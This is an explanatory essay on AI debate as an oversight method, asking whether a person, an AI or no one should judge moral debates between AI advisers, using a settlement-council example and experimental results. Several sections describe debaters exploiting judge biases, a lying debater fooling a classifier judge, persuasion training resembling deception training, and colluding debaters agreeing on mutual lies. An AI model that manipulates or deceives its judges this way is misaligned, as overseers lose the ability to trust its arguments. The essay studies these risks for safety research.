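# Who should judge a moral debate between AI advisers: a person, an AI or no one?

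## What is a debate between AI advisers, and what does the judge do in it?

In an AI debate, two AI systems argue for competing answers to a question before a judge, who then decides which made the better case. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed this procedure at OpenAI, in *AI safety via debate*, as a way for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves. Anyone who wants advice from such a system can use the same procedure to hear more than one side.

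Each of the two systems is an AI adviser, or debater. The human deliberator is the person or group whose question is being debated and who must act on the answer or live with it. The judge is whoever reads the debate and decides which side prevailed. That decision, the verdict, may be binding on the deliberator or only advisory. The deliberator and the judge can be the same person, and whether they are matters a good deal for moral questions.

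The proposal addresses a problem in training AI. People can show a system what to do or, when a task is beyond them, score its attempts. For example, someone who could never program a robot to do a backflip can still recognise one. Scoring fails when people can't tell a good answer from a bad one. A second AI could point out flaws in the answer, but a person may not be able to tell whether those flaws are real, and so would want to hear the first AI's reply, then the second AI's response to it, and so on. Irving and his co-authors turned this potentially endless exchange into a game.

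### The debate game

Two debaters are given a question, and each states an answer. They may give the same one. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. The judge reads the whole exchange and picks a winner. The judge might be instructed, for example, to favour whichever debater "said the most useful true thing". The game is zero-sum: whatever one debater gains, the other loses, so each does best by maximising its own chance of winning.

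In the paper's example, Alice and Bob debate where the judge should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska. Bob says Bali, which is warmer, and a judge who stopped there might well pick Bali. Alice replies that the judge's passport will not arrive in time, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one debater has nothing left to say that it expects to change the judge's mind. It doesn't end when the judge first feels sure, because a judge can feel sure about Bali before remembering the passport. Many points never come up, such as the beaches or the Alaskan summer. The full case for one destination would be a huge branching tree of points and counterpoints, and a debate follows a single path down it. If both debaters are strong and choose their best move at every turn, that path is evidence about the whole tree, much as one game between two strong Go players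 is evidence about which moves were best.

Irving and colleagues gave the idea a mathematical form by replacing the human judge with H, a fast algorithm that never makes a mistake. On its own, H can answer only questions that are easy for it. If one system, Alice, supplies a supporting argument x, H can settle any question q whose correct answer has a proof that H can check. The answer is yes if ∃x H(q, x), meaning that some x satisfies H. If a second system, Bob, replies with y, the condition becomes ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), so Alice wins only if she has an x that H accepts whatever Bob replies. Each further turn adds another ∃ or ∀. If the number of turns can grow as a fixed power of the question's size, debate with perfect play can answer every question in the class PSPACE, which contains all problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes.

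The judge then has little to do, even when the question is how many prime numbers there are below some enormous number. Alice states the total and the count for the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half is wrong too, and Bob says which. Alice splits that half again, Bob picks again, and they continue until they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to do some arithmetic and check whether that number is prime.

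Real judges make mistakes and real debaters have limited computing power, so the theorem does not cover them. For these cases, the proposal rests on its central claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, a debater that lies makes it easy for its opponent to win, and training should push both towards telling the truth as convincingly as they can. The proposal treats the claim as an empirical one, which could hold in one setting and fail in another. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a research agenda from later the same year, asked whether the claim holds beyond statements that are easy to fact-check, and whether people could judge debaters who are better at persuasion and deception than they are.

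### What debaters learn from the judge

A debater's reward depends only on the judge's verdict, not directly on whether its arguments are true, so the judge's standards determine which arguments are worth making. Debaters will look for flaws if the judge likes to see weak points exposed, or build a strong positive case if the judge prefers one. *AI safety via debate* acknowledges that when play is imperfect, as it will be in any practical system, what the debaters do "depends critically on the human judge" and on the judge's instructions.

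The paper's one machine experiment is a small example of this. The judge was an image classifier that had learned to recognise handwritten digits from a few scattered pixels. Two debaters saw the whole digit, committed to rival answers, and took turns revealing pixels, six in all. They could choose which pixels to show but could not fake them. The classifier was right 59.4% of the time from six random pixels and 88.9% of the time after a debate between an honest debater and a liar, which is some support for the central claim. With random pixels its mistakes had no obvious pattern, but in debate the liar succeeded most often by claiming that the image was an 8 or a 9. The paper suggests that this is an artefact of the rules, under which an honest debater could not reveal an empty spot where an 8 would have ink, but the liar had still found a weakness in this particular judge.

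The general danger is that debaters will exploit the judge by winning through features that sway the judge but have no bearing on which answer is right. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), which Irving co-wrote, describes debate as an amplifier. If the judge drops a bias once somebody exposes it, the honest debater can win by exposing it. But if the judge welcomes whatever confirms the bias, the best strategy is to feed it, and the debate may turn out more biased than the judge was to begin with. The paper guesses that debate helps when the judge's ability is above some threshold and does harm when it is below, but leaves open which side people fall on.

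### Training on verdicts and debating live

In the original proposal, the judge's verdicts are used to train the systems. They play many debates, the judge picks the winners, and training reinforces whatever won. Afterwards, a user can ask a question and accept the answer without a debate, relying on the habits the system learned from past ones. Because human time is expensive, most of the verdicts in training could come from a judge model, an AI trained to predict what human judges would decide. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports training language models through debate.

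Moral deliberation, by contrast, calls for a debate that is itself the advice. The deliberator has a decision to make, and the advisers argue about it on the spot. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) comes close to this reading when it describes the 2018 proposal as a scheme for "safely receiving advice from highly capable AI systems". *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) draws a similar distinction between oversight that produces training signals and the position of someone who must decide now whether to accept what one model has told them.

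That last position, one person facing one model, resembles consultancy, the usual comparison for debate, which Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. A single expert argues for one of two answers, chosen at random so that the expert is on the right side half the time, and the judge questions the expert. The researchers gave the consultant twice a debater's word allowance, so that judges saw as much argument either way and any difference would come from having an opponent. They attributed 52% of judges' errors with human consultants to the consultant hiding the relevant evidence, a problem that should grow with the consultant's skill. Consistent with this, *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports a later experiment with AI consultants in which judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and were less accurate as a result. The risk that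 a lone adviser will mislead the judge is the main reason to add a second one.

Suppose a council must choose between two plans for a large territory that people will settle over the coming centuries. Plan A leads to very many lives of modest quality, while Plan B leads to fewer but better lives. Switching plans is impractical once construction is under way. The council has one AI adviser argue for A and another argue for B.

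A debate can still steer the council even though each adviser has an opponent. Steering means moving people's moral conclusions in a direction set by an AI system or its makers rather than by the merits, whether or not anyone intends it. It can enter through the judge both in training and in a live debate. If the judges whose verdicts trained the advisers were easily impressed by large totals, the advisers will have learned to cite large totals, and the council can't easily notice because it never met those judges. In a live debate, if the council adopts the verdict, any leaning the judge has directly affects the council's conclusion, and advisers that can anticipate the leaning will tailor their arguments to it. The two effects can also compound, since the advisers in a live debate may well have been trained on a judge's verdicts.

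Not every influence is steering, since a good argument also moves people. DeliberationBench, described in Cosmos Institute's *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, tries to distinguish the two by measurement. It compares how an AI system shifts people's opinions with how opinions shift in deliberative polls, where citizens discuss an issue before giving their views. Stefan Torges, in *How long is the long reflection?*, a November 2026 essay for the research group Forethought, doubts that outcomes can settle whether an influence is steering. He would look at the means of influence and the quality of the relationship.

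### Why a small lean could matter a great deal

A council's bad choice usually harms one territory, but some philosophers have a much larger deliberation in mind, called the "long reflection". *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) records the Global Priorities Institute's definition of it as a period, perhaps tens of thousands of years, in which civilisation works out what is ultimately of value before it takes some immense and irreversible step such as spreading to the stars. The idea comes from a fear of lock-in, a decision or set of values that later generations cannot practically undo.

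AI advisers could do much of the reflecting. Torges notes that William MacAskill, who introduced the idea in 2018, spoke of ten billion people debating for 10,000 years, but that by 2026 thinkers in the field were seriously considering a reflection of weeks or months. The more a society shortens its reflection, the more of it passes through AI systems. A bias too slight to notice in any one debate could then push thousands of debates in the same direction.

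People may also be poorly equipped to catch it. In *The Long (Self-)Correction*, Wei Dai lists as one of humanity's flaws that plausible-sounding philosophical arguments easily lead people astray. The philosopher Toby Ord, replying to Dai, is more hopeful, but his hope depends on a slow process that gives people time to learn about the traps and avoid them. Ideally, this process would take thousands of years and happen before anyone builds superintelligent AI. *AI strategy given the need for good reflection* takes a compatible view of technology, judging paths that make many people wiser and better at coordinating to be safer than an abrupt handover to a single controlling system.

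### Moral questions have no answer key

Testing the judge could guard against steering through the judge, but it requires an independently known correct answer to score the verdict against, and nobody has such an answer for plan A and plan B. The digits had one, as did the questions that Michael and colleagues used, which concerned short stories that the debaters could read and the judges could not. Even the heated claims about COVID-19 in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) were factual, so the researchers could score their judges for accuracy.

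*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* argues that debate is needed only where developers have no source of truth to train on directly, but that without one nobody can measure whether debate gave the right answer. The paper proposes testing judges on verifiable questions and hoping that their skill carries over. Zhang and colleagues prove guarantees for a person checking a model's claims, but only for claims with a definite truth value. People already bring AI systems questions that have no definite truth value, as Tennant, Henke and colleagues (2026) point out in *Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs*.

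A moral question can have a right answer even if there is no answer key. Moral realists hold that there are moral facts, and one of the two plans may be better than the other. But no one can find out which by a method that all parties to the dispute would accept. Torges adds that, on most views, discovery can't settle the whole question, because people also have to choose what to value.

The argument about primes ended in a number that the judge could test, but an argument about plan A may narrow down to whether adding a life barely worth living makes the world better, and there the judge can consult only a moral sentiment. The usual method for questions with many considerations, in which one debater sums up how they balance and the other challenges a single item in the sum, doesn't solve this problem. *AI safety via debate* says the method works perfectly when the considerations combine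 by something as simple as addition, but the supporters of A and B disagree about whether wellbeing adds up across lives. It is also unclear what the advisers would know that the council does not. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), an experiment on subjective questions, found such a difference in knowledge very hard to create for moral reasoning.

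The 2018 paper anticipates part of this problem. It notes that a reader could easily believe in debate for telling cats from dogs and still doubt it for complex moral questions, and it asks whether people can be argued out of "initially wrong moral sentiments". It leaves that question open and experiments on value judgements to future work, but it suggests picking a domain where people's unaided answers tend to be biased and testing whether a debate of two or three steps reduces the bias. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* gives the example of screening job applications that differ only in how white or African American the applicant's name sounds. Nobody knows whether a given applicant deserves the job, but most people agree that the name should make no difference, so researchers can check whether debate reduces its effect. The council lacks even this kind of agreed standard, because people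 who have thought hard about A and B disagree about which sentiment is mistaken.

### Who could give the verdict

When the advisers have finished, the council can proceed in three ways. Its members can judge the debate themselves, with whatever prejudices they already had. They can give the transcript to a third AI system and ask which side won. Or no one declares a winner, and the members still have to vote on a plan after reading both cases. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) compares human judges with AI judges weaker than the debaters. An AI judge may be more patient than the members and have no stake in the territory, but it may also gain the power to steer the council, which each adviser had limited in the other.

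## How well can people judge such debates?

One objection to a human judge is that people mostly go on believing what they already believed. Psychologists call it belief bias when someone accepts an argument because its conclusion seems right, whether or not it follows from the premises. *AI safety via debate* lists this first among its reasons to worry and says the format can make it worse. A debate follows a single line of argument, which may depend on premises that both debaters accept but the judge doesn't. Suppose the adviser for plan B tells the council that crowded settlements always end in famine, a false claim that most members already believe. The adviser for plan A has a good reply that relies on figures for modern crop yields. If the members distrust the figures, the reply won't persuade them, and because the advisers agree about the figures, the debate may never establish them.

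The paper lists five possible remedies. Several randomly chosen judges could vote. Developers could give more weight to people who judge well, and cognitive ability and open-mindedness might help identify them, since psychologists have partly predicted belief bias from these traits. Better instructions might help, because people can score higher on science tests when told to answer from what they know rather than what they believe. Judges might also improve with teaching or practice. If none of these works, it may be enough to know which questions people judge badly and not rely on debate for those. The evidence for these remedies is mixed. For instance, two of the cited studies found that time pressure affects belief bias, but another did not.

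Most of these remedies suit factual questions better than moral ones. A vote cancels out mistakes that differ from judge to judge, but it preserves a prejudice that nearly everyone shares. Giving good judges more weight requires identifying them, and one of the paper's suggestions is to compare each judge with the majority. On a moral question, that could reward judges for sharing the majority's prejudice.

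### Debates about a text the judge could not read

In the first experiments with human judges, which Parrish and colleagues reported in two papers from 2022, debates of one or two turns did not help people answer hard reading-comprehension questions. Michael and colleagues had more success a year later with debates that continued until the judge chose to stop. Nineteen people, twelve of them undergraduates on New York University's debate team, acted as debaters and judges. Only the debaters had read the story in question. The judge saw their arguments and some short passages that the software had verified as quotations. Judges chose the right answer in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, a barely statistically significant difference (p = 0.04). The two best judges made no mistakes in their combined 36 debates, and everyone in the top half was right at least 90% of the time.

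The researchers also tagged each of the roughly two dozen debates that the judge got wrong with one or more causes. In 38%, the judge had missed a clear argument from the honest debater. In 29%, the dishonest debater had appealed to a false intuition, and in 25%, the judge had stopped after a single round, before either debater could refute the other. Rhetoric and style accounted for only 8%, or about two debates. Many of these errors look preventable. Requiring judges to hear at least one more round, for example, would prevent the hasty verdicts. Overconfidence may be harder to fix. When judges were at least 95% sure, they were right 88% of the time.

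Those results came from human debaters. When Michael and colleagues had the language model GPT-4 do the arguing, debate showed no advantage, with judges right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, found a clearer benefit with AI debaters on the same kind of question. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, 78% after a consultancy and 60% when they had only the question and the two answers. The team had selected these judges, keeping the twenty-one of thirty who agreed best with one another and gave the best explanations. Letting judges question the debaters made no difference to accuracy, but accuracy rose to 94% when the researchers dropped every verdict in which the judge was less than 75% confident, which left about 65% of the questions. This supports the idea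 of finding out which questions people can't judge, at least where leaving a question unanswered does little harm.

In both of these later experiments, however, the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, and they could show the judge verified quotations from it. Khan and colleagues say that without such quotations, a debater defending the wrong answer could make up a whole alternative story and the judge could not find out. The judges also had no beliefs for a debater to exploit. In 91% of the debates that Michael and colleagues ran, the judge began by giving each answer a probability between 45% and 55%. These researchers warn that debate may work differently on ethical and political questions, and they did not test judges with strong views. (*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* later did, though only on factual claims.) The council's members, by contrast, have strong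 views about how many people there should be, and neither adviser has a hidden text that would settle the question.

### What slanted rhetoric does to a verdict

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, October 2026) reports a harder test for human judges. The researchers took four detective stories with known culprits and had one AI debater accuse the culprit while another accused an innocent suspect. To make the cases hard, they picked the innocent suspect whom readers had found most suspicious. Each debater set the scene, argued its case and gave a rebuttal, and both had to stick to the facts of the story.

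The researchers then rewrote one side's argument and rebuttal to exploit a known weakness in human judgment. They used four kinds of slant: leaning on first impressions, speaking at greater length, reasoning fallaciously and using professional-sounding jargon. For each of the four stories, they applied each kind of slant to the debater accusing the culprit and, in separate debates, to the one accusing the innocent suspect, with two versions of each. Including one unslanted debate per story, this made 4 × (1 + 4 × 2 × 2) = 68 debates. Because the slant favoured the truth as often as it opposed it, the researchers could separate the effect of the rhetoric from the effect of arguing for the right answer.

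The analysis covers 369 people, recruited online, who each read one debate and named the culprit, with a small bonus for being right. Liu and colleagues fitted the model

logit P(Y = 1) = α + βX,

where Y = 1 means that the participant sided with the first speaker, and X is +1 if the first speaker's case was slanted, −1 if the second speaker's was, and 0 if neither was. The logit is the logarithm of the odds. The reported effect is half the difference between the predicted probabilities at X = +1 and X = −1. It came to 8.6 percentage points in favour of the slanted side, with a 95% interval from 2.9 to 14.2. Moving the slant from one debater to the other would therefore shift the predicted vote by about 17 points.

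The study doesn't show which of the four kinds of slant was responsible for the overall effect. The estimates ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 points for length, but there was no evidence that the four differed. None was statistically significant on its own, since each was based on a small share of the participants.

The measured effect may also be larger than ordinary rhetoric would produce, because the researchers screened the debates. Six AI models judged each slanted debate in advance, and the researchers kept it only if at least one model moved towards the slanted side and none moved away. Otherwise they generated a new one. But training on verdicts similarly reinforces whatever wins, so the screened debates may be a fair imitation of what a trained debater would produce. Liu and colleagues told their models to use these rhetorical tricks and did not study whether debaters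 would learn them in training.

Speaking order seemed to matter even more. Participants were right 63% of the time when the debater accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when that debater spoke second. But there were only four stories, and each kept the same order throughout, so the gap may partly reflect which two stories were easier to judge. The slant does not have this problem, because it changed sides within every story.

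Among participants who explained their choice, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, and the rest 46%. Liu and colleagues suggest steering judges' attention towards such evidence, perhaps with checklists like those legal scholars have proposed for courtroom judges. The figures don't show that this would work, since the people who focused on physical evidence may have done better because they read more carefully. It is also unclear what the council's checklist would contain. It could include whether an adviser answered the other's objection, but plans A and B offer no equivalent of physical evidence such as a fingerprint.

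### Moral judgment shifts with order and wording

Nobody can score the council's verdict for accuracy, but researchers can test moral judgments for consistency. If the order of two cases, or a change of wording that doesn't alter the facts, changes how people answer the same question, then something other than the merits has influenced at least some of them.

The best-known example is a problem that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1981. A disease is about to kill 600 people, and officials can choose either a programme with a certain result or a gamble. 72% of people chose the certain programme when it was described as saving 200 people, but only 22% chose it when it was described as 400 people dying.

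Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise, and Reflection*, found that people with training in ethics don't see through this either. According to Schwitzgebel's summary, *Professional Philosophers' Susceptibility to Order Effects and Framing Effects* (2014), the participants were hundreds of academics with graduate degrees in philosophy and a comparison group with graduate degrees in other fields. They judged two problems of the disease type and two versions of the trolley problem. In one version, someone can save five people by switching a runaway trolley onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In the other, the only way to save the five is to push someone into its path. The philosophers' answers shifted substantially with both wording and order, at least as much as the other academics' did. The researchers also made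 some participants wait and encouraged them to think of other versions of the case and other ways to describe it. Neither this nor familiarity with the problems or expertise in the subject reduced the effects.

In an earlier experiment, *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) again found order effects of similar size in philosophers and other people, this time on cases about side effects, omissions and moral luck. The order in which philosophers read the cases also substantially affected which general principles they endorsed afterwards. This is more troubling for anyone who hopes to deliberate from principles, which are supposed to correct our reactions to particular cases. Here the reactions seem to have shaped the principles, after being shaped themselves by the order of the cases. Later work has confirmed that philosophers are open to order effects, according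 to *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a guest post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous.

These results do not make moral judgment worthless, because one order may bring out a consideration that the other hides, and an average shift in a group doesn't mean that everybody in it wavered. But psychology experiments usually randomize the order, whereas advisers choose theirs. The adviser for plan B can begin by asking the council to imagine billions of people whose lives are barely worth living. If the members then adopt a principle against creating such lives, they will apply it to everything they hear afterwards.

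Debate offers some protection, because the other adviser has a strong incentive to redescribe the choice in terms that favour plan A. The philosophers were only asked to think of other descriptions themselves, so debate could help where the delay did not, though how much is uncertain. To reduce the effect of order, *AI safety via debate* suggests that the debaters make their statements simultaneously, or hold two debates so that each goes first once. The council could also have half its members hear the advisers in one order and half in the other. If the halves reached different verdicts, the members would at least learn that their answer depended on who had spoken first.

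### Persuasion can steer a human judge

AI debaters can steer a council that judges its own debate, even though no AI system decides anything, because debaters trained on human verdicts learn what wins those verdicts. If a developer tries to make a system good at moral philosophy by having professional philosophers grade its arguments, training will favour arguments that philosophers find convincing. Some of these will also be correct, but without an answer key, training can't separate them from the rest. The system could therefore become extremely persuasive on behalf of a mistaken theory, even if it is sincere and well-meaning.

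*AI safety via debate* concedes that training systems to be as convincing as possible sounds a lot like training them to deceive. The paper considers softening the competition by rewarding both debaters when both are honest, but concludes that this would make matters worse. Nobody has an independent definition of honesty, so the two could settle on a pair of lies that support each other. The paper also points out that other systems that learn from rewards can learn to fool whatever gives the rewards.

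The best evidence on the other side comes from Khan and colleagues, who made their debaters more persuasive. The models drafted each argument several times, and another model kept the draft it expected to convince a judge. AI judges became more accurate, because persuasiveness helped the debater with the right answer more than its opponent. When the same methods made a lone consultant more persuasive, accuracy fell. So making debaters more persuasive need not mislead judges, provided there is an opponent. But these debaters were quoting from a text, and a debater defending the wrong answer had to explain away passages that contradicted it. Moral debates lack that check, and the researchers did not test whether human judges benefited in the same way.

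Wei Dai has long worried about what happens without such a check. In the discussion of *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* (Dai, 2019), he argued that AI systems might corrupt the values of the people overseeing them, intentionally or not. One of the two technical solutions he found most promising was to understand philosophical reasoning well enough that an AI system could tell good arguments from merely persuasive ones. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, was more hopeful about unintended corruption. He replied that overseers who care about philosophy will already be thinking about how their values might drift, and that a system that accepts their guidance would take care not to corrupt them. He was much less sure about deliberate attempts. Shah's answer seems reasonable for an assistant that aims to serve its overseers, but a debater aims to win and will protect the judge's values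 only as far as the judge rewards it for doing so.

The same disagreement came up over a plan to use debate in practice. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, set out what a developer would have to show before trusting an AI system trained this way. One requirement is what the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), where most of them work, calls "good human input". Judges' random mistakes should cancel out over many debates, but systematic ones won't, and UK AISI expects this to be among the hardest parts of the plan. One proposed remedy is to let debaters block claims on which people are likely to be systematically wrong. The sketch applies only to questions about AI research and excludes those that involve value judgements, so it doesn't cover debates like the council's.

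Responding to the plan, Dai argued that human philosophy is path dependent, meaning that the conclusions people reach depend on which ideas they happened to accept along the way. People easily adopt wrong ideas and are then hard to talk out of them. His examples are the split between analytic and continental philosophy and the confident disagreements among analytic philosophers. He hopes that people left to themselves still make progress in the long run, but suspects that the process is too fragile to survive much deliberate outside pressure.

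The examples don't quite establish this. Philosophers might disagree for centuries simply because the questions are hard, in which case a different starting point would have produced the same disagreements. Schwitzgebel and Cushman's finding that people's principles shifted is closer to what Dai needs, because chance alone determined what people read first. But their experiment tested which principles people endorsed shortly after reading a few cases, while Dai is talking about traditions that last for generations.

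A more hopeful response is that philosophy can be useful before anyone has finished it. Newtonian physics is wrong, but it works across a wide range of conditions, and physicists began to see its limits long before they had anything to replace it. Similarly, advisers might know roughly where a moral theory can be trusted and tell the council when a question falls outside that range. This is a sensible policy when the council can wait. But Plans A and B involve just the kind of case on which theories of population give different answers, and the council has to decide before construction starts. Dai also doubts that philosophers know the limits of their theories as well as physicists knew Newton's, and philosophers' record of confident disagreement gives his doubt some support.

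### When an opponent can expose a trick

Defenders of debate answer the worry about persuasion by arguing that each adviser faces an opponent who gains by exposing its tricks. *AI safety via debate* makes this argument even for the extreme case of an AI system that tries to talk the judge into something dangerous. If statements are short, manipulating the judge should take several of them, and the other debater can win by pointing out the manipulation.

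Liu and colleagues found that participants who correctly identified the slanted side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Only 30% of participants identified it. The researchers asked about bias after the verdict, so some people may have become suspicious of a debater because they had already decided against it.

The experiment by Liu and colleagues is weak evidence for their conclusion that rhetoric can sway people even when the other side has a chance to respond. When they slanted one debater's speeches, they left the other's unchanged. The opponent was therefore answering an argument that participants never read, and could not have mentioned the slant. The 8.6-point shift measures the effect of slanted speeches when nobody points out the slant. An opponent who did so might reduce the shift considerably, and a further experiment should test this.

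Exposing misleading arguments may not always be enough. The debaters have to be about equally strong, because a much stronger one could mislead the judge in ways that its opponent cannot refute. The 2018 paper proposes using two copies of the same system, but copies share blind spots, so neither will expose an error that both find convincing. The judge also has to act on what the opponent reveals. The paper describes a debater who makes one emotionally powerful point and one weaker point. If the opponent shows that the weaker point was misleading, the debater should lose, but the judge may be tempted to keep believing the powerful one. An opponent that foresees this may use its turn to make a powerful point of its own instead of exposing the misleading one.

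It can also be hard to say what counts as a trick in a moral debate. Suppose the adviser for plan A describes in detail one child who will live if the council chooses A and will never exist if it chooses B. The adviser for plan B calls this emotional manipulation. The adviser for A replies that the council can't weigh lives it has not tried to imagine. If the debate were about a detective story, researchers could test whether such descriptions make people better or worse at naming the culprit. In the council's debate, whether the description is a distraction depends on whether possible people have a claim on us, which is a large part of what the council is trying to decide.

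An opposing adviser helps the judge least when a bias favours neither side. Each adviser gains by attacking whatever gives its rival an advantage, but has no such reason to attack an assumption they share. If both advisers treat the choice as one between more wellbeing in total and more wellbeing per person, the council may never hear that it could build less now and leave the decision to the settlers. Michael and colleagues warn of a danger of this kind, that debaters might get a judge to commit to a framing of the question that leads to an answer against the judge's own interests.

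## How can an AI judge bring steering back in?

If the council's members doubt their own judgment, they can leave the verdict to an AI judge. The argument that this would reintroduce steering has four steps.

1. The council set up a debate because it did not trust any single AI adviser to lead its thinking.
2. Debaters adapt to whatever the judge rewards.
3. On a moral question, the judge has to weigh considerations against one another, and no answer key fixes the weights.
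4. So whoever or whatever sets an AI judge's weights sets the outcome, and a single AI system is leading the council after all.

There is good evidence that debaters adapt to what a judge prefers. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, trained a small language model at Google DeepMind to argue about 156 dilemmas from classic novels. The model was both debater and judge. It wrote eight arguments at a time, compared them in pairs and was rewarded for the ones it had judged best. As judge, it favoured words like "must" and "should" more than any other feature of style the researchers tracked. By its second pass through the dilemmas, it was using such words more often, even allowing for the length of its answers. Its moral judgment did not improve, and its accuracy on a test about the morals of fables fell from 56.5% to 53.4%.

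Both sides also accept that there is no answer key. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog, in *Can AI do philosophy?*, is hopeful about AI philosophy but thinks the biggest challenge is that nobody can generally verify the answers. The last step, from the weights to the outcome, needs the most defence.

### A change of weights changes the winner

Suppose the advisers agree on all the facts and even on how the plans compare. Relative to plan B, plan A scores +4 for the number of lives, −3 for their quality and −2 for reversibility, since a crowded territory is harder to thin out than a sparse one is to fill. The judge multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the results. With weights of 0.3 for number, 0.35 for quality and 0.35 for reversibility, plan A gets

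0.3 × 4 + 0.35 × (−3) + 0.35 × (−2) = −0.55,

and B wins. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, it gets

0.5 × 4 + 0.3 × (−3) + 0.2 × (−2) = +0.7,

and A wins. No debater said anything false in either case, so an opponent looking for lies to expose would have found none. A smaller change would have been enough. If quality and reversibility share the remaining weight equally, A wins as soon as number gets more than about 0.385.

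If a language model reads a debate and chooses a plan on balance, it has in effect traded more lives against better lives at some rate, even though it doesn't literally do this sum. That rate doesn't come from the facts of the case.

The advisers can also argue about the weights. The adviser for B might show that a heavy weight on number commits the council to preferring an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living. Anyone who finds that intolerable will lower the weight. Arguments like this can narrow the range of reasonable weights, and if every remaining weighting favours B, B should win whoever is judging. The argument about steering therefore applies only where the remaining weightings lead to different verdicts. Population ethics seems to be such a case, since people who know all the standard arguments still disagree. They disagree partly about how much an intolerable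 implication should count against a theory, so the judge must set that weight too.

An experiment in *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (Giovannelli and Kent, 2026) comes close to testing this. An AI adjudicator scores each side of an exchange for logic and for ethics, and the user decides how much each score counts. The same language model played both an "Empiricist" and a "Supernaturalist" in debates about whether free will exists, with ten debates under each of three settings. The Empiricist did better in eight debates when only logic counted, and in all ten when logic and ethics counted equally. When only ethics counted, under a duty-based moral theory, the Supernaturalist did at least as well as the Empiricist in nine.

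The reversal is less dramatic than it sounds, because the adjudicator left 73% of exchanges unresolved when judging on ethics alone. The debaters had mostly been arguing about logic. Both sides also finished with equally strong positions by the system's own measure. The arguments varied across settings, since the debaters revised their positions after each round of verdicts. Still, they started from the same positions every time, and the researchers changed only the adjudicator's standards.

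Human judges also have weights. If the council judges its own debate, the weights are its members' own, and a verdict that follows from them is not steering, though the advisers may have influenced the weights along the way. An AI judge gets its weights from its training and instructions, and the instructions can include an opinion. For some of their AI judges, Carro and colleagues wrote a prompt that stated a prior belief and told the judge to respond "authentically from this perspective". Such beliefs matter in subjective debates, according to *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment*. An AI judge's weights might happen to be right, and it would then be following the merits, but the council could not tell.

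### One judge for a hundred councils

A judge's leaning matters more when many groups rely on it. Imagine 100 councils, each facing the same choice between A and B and each judging its own debate. If every council is equally likely to lean either way, and their leanings are independent, about 50 will choose A. The standard deviation is √(100 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 5, so the number will almost always be between 35 and 65. If they all use the same AI judge and it gives the same verdict each time, either all 100 will choose A or none will. If A is the wrong choice, every council or none will make that mistake, instead of about half.

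But people's leanings are not independent either. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, make this point in defence of using one algorithm for every decision of a certain type, such as whom to hire. Hiring managers tend to overrate attractive candidates and underrate those with a non-native accent, so a hundred managers can easily make the same mistake. If ρ is the correlation between any two councils' verdicts, the standard deviation becomes

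5 × √(1 + 99ρ).

A correlation of 0.1 raises it from 5 to 16.5, and a correlation of 0.3 raises it to about 28. A correlation of 1 raises it to 50, the same as with a shared judge.

So comparing an even split with a unanimous verdict exaggerates the difference. Councils from a single culture might agree almost as often as if they had shared a judge. The remaining difference is that the company running a shared judge can change all 100 verdicts with one update, on purpose or by accident. Nobody can change people's shared leanings all at once, which come from upbringing, culture and the arguments they happen to have heard. Using 100 different AI judges might not help much, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports, from three datasets, that more accurate models make similar mistakes.

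Agreement alone is not evidence of steering, because if plan B is clearly better, everyone should want 100 verdicts for B. Jo (2026) argues in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that any claim that AI models agree too much depends on the chosen baseline for how often independent models would agree. Nobody knows how much agreement to expect on plans A and B from 100 judges who were simply getting it right.

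Hedden and Raghavan conclude that using one algorithm is less of a problem than its critics suppose. The objection they find perhaps most compelling is that using one algorithm may leave good alternatives untried. In their simulation, a series of people choose between two options of unknown value, and each takes whichever has done better so far. When everyone shares one record, early bad luck can lead them all to avoid the better option permanently. Groups with separate records were more likely, collectively, to find out which option was better. Similarly, if all 100 councils choose B, no one will ever see how people live under A. Seeing it might change how people weigh the considerations, though it wouldn't settle the moral question.

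### Checking the judge takes another judge

A cautious council will want evidence that its AI judge judges well. Without an answer key, someone has to decide which of its verdicts were mistakes. If a second AI system does this, the council needs a reason to trust that system's weights too, and adding a third to check the second only repeats the problem. If a person does it, the council's trust in the AI judge rests on the human judgment it had hoped to improve on.

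Agreement between two AI judges helps only to the extent that their errors are independent. Suppose each is right 80% of the time on questions with two possible answers. If their errors are independent, they are right 94% of the time when they agree. If they make exactly the same errors, they always agree and are still right only 80% of the time. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that AI outputs may be more correlated than human ones because the systems share weights, data and training processes.

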